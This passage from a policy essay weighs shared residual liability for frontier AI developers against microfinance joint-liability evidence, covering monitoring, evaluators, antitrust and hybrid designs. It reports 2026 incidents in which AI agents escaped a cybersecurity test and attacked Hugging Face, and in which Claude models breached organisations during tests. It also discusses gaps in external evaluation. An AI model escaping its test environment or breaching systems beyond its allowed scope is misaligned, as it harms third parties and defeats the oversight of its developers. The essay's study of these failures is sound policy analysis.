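Two failures would bankrupt all five companies, including three that had done nothing wrong. Friedman worried about bankrupting the company best placed to prevent further harm, and here no solvent company would remain to repair the flaw. Capping what each rival owes would prevent this, but victims would receive less compensation.

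### Whether monitoring would prevent disasters

At Green Bank, women who stayed jointly liable knew more about one another's missed payments and fined one another more, but they repaid no better than women who did not stay jointly liable. Jointly liable AI developers might likewise monitor one another more closely without preventing any more harm.

The Philippine result may be too pessimistic a guide, though, because Green Bank had other strong ways to get its money back. Joint liability helped most at Saath, which had few. AI developers look more like Saath's borrowers because the law that applies to them is weak. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself accepts that no institution yet has the authority and technical skill to decide when a model is too dangerous to build.

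But some of Saath's improvement probably came from partners paying for one another. That benefit carries over well to AI developers, since in the example victims receive $600 billion instead of $200 billion even if no developer ever looks at a rival's work. There is much less evidence that joint liability makes people take fewer risks. Giné and Karlan found no difference in the kinds of business women ran, and in Mongolia women with risky projects expanded them faster under joint liability. A lender may not mind a risky project if somebody repays the loan, but the public would much rather avoid a catastrophe than be compensated for it. The lenders' record is therefore better evidence that joint liability would compensate victims than that it would prevent disasters.

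The rarity of AI disasters makes them even harder to prevent. A Grameen borrower's partners found out that she was in trouble when she missed a single instalment. In the example, the five developers together cause a disaster about once in 20 years, so the other four might first learn that one of them was careless from the disaster itself. Developers would need a similar early warning, and near misses are the obvious candidate.

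Developers would also need to see what their rivals were doing. Villagers could see whether there were hens in a neighbour's yard, but developers keep their unreleased models and training methods secret. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already available to the public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also share some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how this works.

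### Who found the failures of 2026

The two sets of incidents in 2026 give some idea of who notices when a developer loses control of its models. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls this the first verifiable case of a major developer losing control of its own model during a structured test.

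Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, then documented what had happened.

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Claude models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, about three months before the public knew. METR later began investigating these incidents too.

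In these accounts a victim, the developers and outside evaluators played a part, but no rival did. This is only weak evidence against Friedman's rule, since rivals had no financial reason to look and neither failure was the kind of catastrophe his rule covers. The stronger evidence is that rivals could hardly have seen anything if they had looked. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even outside experts testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Rivals usually see a model only after its release. Apollo tests AI models and is becoming the kind of evaluator it recommends, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

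Rivals did respond once the failure was public. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the Hugging Face incident in an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI supported him the same day. Developers can evidently put pressure on one another without being liable for one another, at least when someone else has uncovered the failure.

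### Whether outsiders could do the loan officer's job

In Green Bank's new villages, loan officers spent more time on the centres with individual liability, and women there repaid as well as those who guaranteed one another's loans. If professional staff can monitor borrowers as well as their neighbours do, outside evaluators might be able to monitor AI developers in place of their rivals.

Outside evaluators already see more than rival developers do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw text of those models' reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish all the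 relevant information itself, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. A company that won't publish such information is even less likely to give it to a competitor, but it may show it to an evaluator.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that the agreements fell short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

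Evaluators, however, lack the power of Green Bank's loan officers, who could refuse a woman her next loan. AI developers decide what evaluators may see. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

Evaluators may also depend on the companies they check. Green Bank paid its own officers, but Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that nobody who assesses a developer should have other significant business with it.

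Methods for testing AI models are also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very hard to make test results informative about anything beyond the particular settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A loan officer can learn about a borrower much more easily by visiting their shop.

Government inspectors could have the power that evaluators lack, but Friedman doubts that they could keep up with the technology. An inspectorate could get much of the knowledge he thinks it would lack by hiring evaluators or requiring developers to let evaluators in. It would not compensate victims, though, so it could replace shared residual liability only as a means of monitoring.

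### Careful developers and competitors

Reliable borrowers had reason to dislike joint liability, although the evidence that it kept them away was only suggestive. Careful developers would have more reason to dislike it. In the example, a developer that posed no risk would still pay an average of $4 billion a year for its rivals' disasters. If it left, the other four would each pay an average of $4 billion a year for their rivals' disasters, up from $3 billion.

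Borrowers could choose their partners, and in Ghatak's model the safe ones pair up with one another. A legal mandate would put every frontier developer into a single group, much as the Juhudi scheme in Kenya made members liable for the loans of a whole association. However, a developer can't leave as easily as a borrower can, because it would have to stop building the most capable models or move to a country without the rule.

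A law could instead let developers form their own groups, as long as every developer joined one. If nobody would guarantee a company, regulators would learn something important about it. But rivals might shut a company out because it was a strong competitor. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal briefing, advises companies that cooperate on safety to consider whether they are excluding others unfairly.

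Competition between lenders weakened the threat of losing future credit, but this problem mostly doesn't arise with AI developers. A company that operates in the United States can't switch to another American legal system with easier terms, so the threat would not weaken as the market grew.

Competition between members matters much more for developers than for borrowers. The women in a lending group rarely gained much when a partner's business failed. If a rival's bankruptcy brought each surviving developer customers worth $30 billion, its net loss from the disaster would be $70 billion, and the value of cutting that rival's risk to 0.8% would fall from $0.2 billion to $0.14 billion. A developer could also gain from slowing a rival down when there was no danger. If delaying a rival's model were worth $1 billion in extra sales, that would be five times what the monitoring developer saves in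 expected damages. Its warnings might then reflect its interest in sales more than the rival's safety.

Developers already share one kind of loss. Trout expects that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. If a rival's disaster would cost each of the other developers $50 billion in lost business, each already saves an expected $0.1 billion a year when that rival cuts its annual risk from 1% to 0.8%. Shared residual liability would triple the incentive to get rivals to reduce their risk, but the existing incentive has not obviously worked, since developers still race one another.

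AI developers mostly lack the social sanctions that made Grameen's members pay. Employees of rival developers have some ties, and in July 2026 senior staff from several companies signed a joint statement about the pressure not to slow down alone. But a company can't shame another the way a centre shamed Vanu's neighbours in Rahman's village. In Besley and Coate's model, weak sanctions lead a borrower to abandon her own debt because of her partner's. They do less damage among developers, because a court can seize a developer's assets. Developers would still need some way of punishing a reckless rival, and the most effective ways might be illegal.

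### Antitrust limits on what rivals may do

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. When competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering any justification.

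Felstead applies this to a scheme by two AI governance researchers, Alaga and Schuett, in which developers stop work on a type of model when tests find a dangerous ability. A developer that decides on its own to pause is unlikely to break the law, because it has no agreement with anyone. A contract between developers to pause together might be illegal whatever its purpose. Felstead thinks separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. If a law required the pause, developers would only be obeying it.

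Safety might not be a defence to an antitrust claim. An association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers could not rely on that.

Shared residual liability would not solve this problem. Developers would have to pay for one another's disasters, but any agreement they made to reduce those payments would still be a private agreement between competitors. In the hens example, one woman persuades another not to try the trading venture. Two developers that agreed not to release a risky model would be doing much the same thing, and antitrust law is strictest about agreements of that kind.

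Friedman thinks that genuine safety agreements would probably survive the rule of reason, and suggested his exemption only to remove any doubt. Amodei has asked for something narrower, a waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October 2026, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

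Proposals for an antitrust exemption have found little support. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect large companies from new competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies share this worry. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted government guidance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts, but former officials of both antitrust agencies have likewise said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption.

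Antitrust guidance would give developers limited reassurance. The Justice Department invites companies to ask in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and relaunched this programme on 8 July 2026. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) notes that less than a month later the department withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. Such letters don't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. A federal law on joint research limits damages to the actual loss for qualifying projects, but it excludes agreements that restrict output.

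Private lawsuits are a real risk. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, paying subscribers to four chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers accept that each company may slow its own work but object to the companies doing so collectively. Their case relies heavily on public statements. Whether or not they win, the lawsuit will probably make developers' lawyers more cautious about any agreement with a rival.

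Rivals can still warn one another about technical dangers. In 2014 the two federal agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law, and Mondaq's briefing treats incident reports and weaknesses in AI models as similar. Discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of development is much riskier legally.

A mutual insurer might also face antitrust trouble. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a July appeals court ruling that revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels. The plaintiffs say the hotels gave private data to the same pricing software, knowing that their competitors did too. Another appeals court rejected a similar case in 2025. An insurer that collected developers' secrets and told them how to behave would not be setting prices, but its lawyers would have to explain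 why its case was different from the hotels'.

### Designs between full liability and none

Green Bank's phased-in contract made women jointly liable only for their first loan. Developers could similarly guarantee one another for a few years while regulators and insurers learned to judge them. But a woman who repaid her first loan had shown that she could make many weekly payments, whereas five years without a catastrophe would show very little about a developer. A developer with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe has a 95% chance of getting through five years without one, and a developer with a 3% risk has an 86% chance. Developers would therefore have to pass inspections to be released from the guarantee.

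Phasing in the amount would be more useful. Rivals could start by covering a small share of the unpaid damages and take on more as regulators found better ways to measure risk. Careful developers would then not face enormous bills based mostly on their size.

Developers could also report on one another without being liable, as borrowers do under cross-reporting. This works when neighbours know the truth and have little reason to lie. A developer's employees know what it is doing, but its competitors know little about its unreleased models and could profit from raising a false alarm.

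Those employees may find it risky to speak. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Helen Todd's borrowers, who had no employer to fear, also knew what their neighbours were doing and said nothing to the bank. A reporting system for AI would need to protect employees who report to regulators or evaluators, and would probably get more information from them than from rivals.

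Embedded evaluators avoid much of the antitrust problem, because each developer can admit them without making any agreement with its competitors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test whether a developer's safety claims are true and publish the results. At present, a developer that fails such a test suffers only some damage to its reputation.

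A law could connect these results to shared residual liability by requiring developers to admit evaluators and having a regulator use the findings to set each company's share of its rivals' unpaid damages. In the example, a developer that halved its risk could then get most of the $1.7 billion a year that it would not get under a formula based on size. The incentive would go to the company that has to take the precaution, and rivals would not have to inspect one another or agree on anything.

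Such a scheme would rely on tests that researchers do not yet trust to predict how a model will behave outside testing. Evaluators might also feel pressure to be lenient if their findings could cost a client billions of dollars, just as Grameen's staff had reason to avoid flexi loans when head office gave awards for perfect repayment. Charging all developers a levy and letting the regulator choose the evaluators would reduce that pressure but would not improve the tests.
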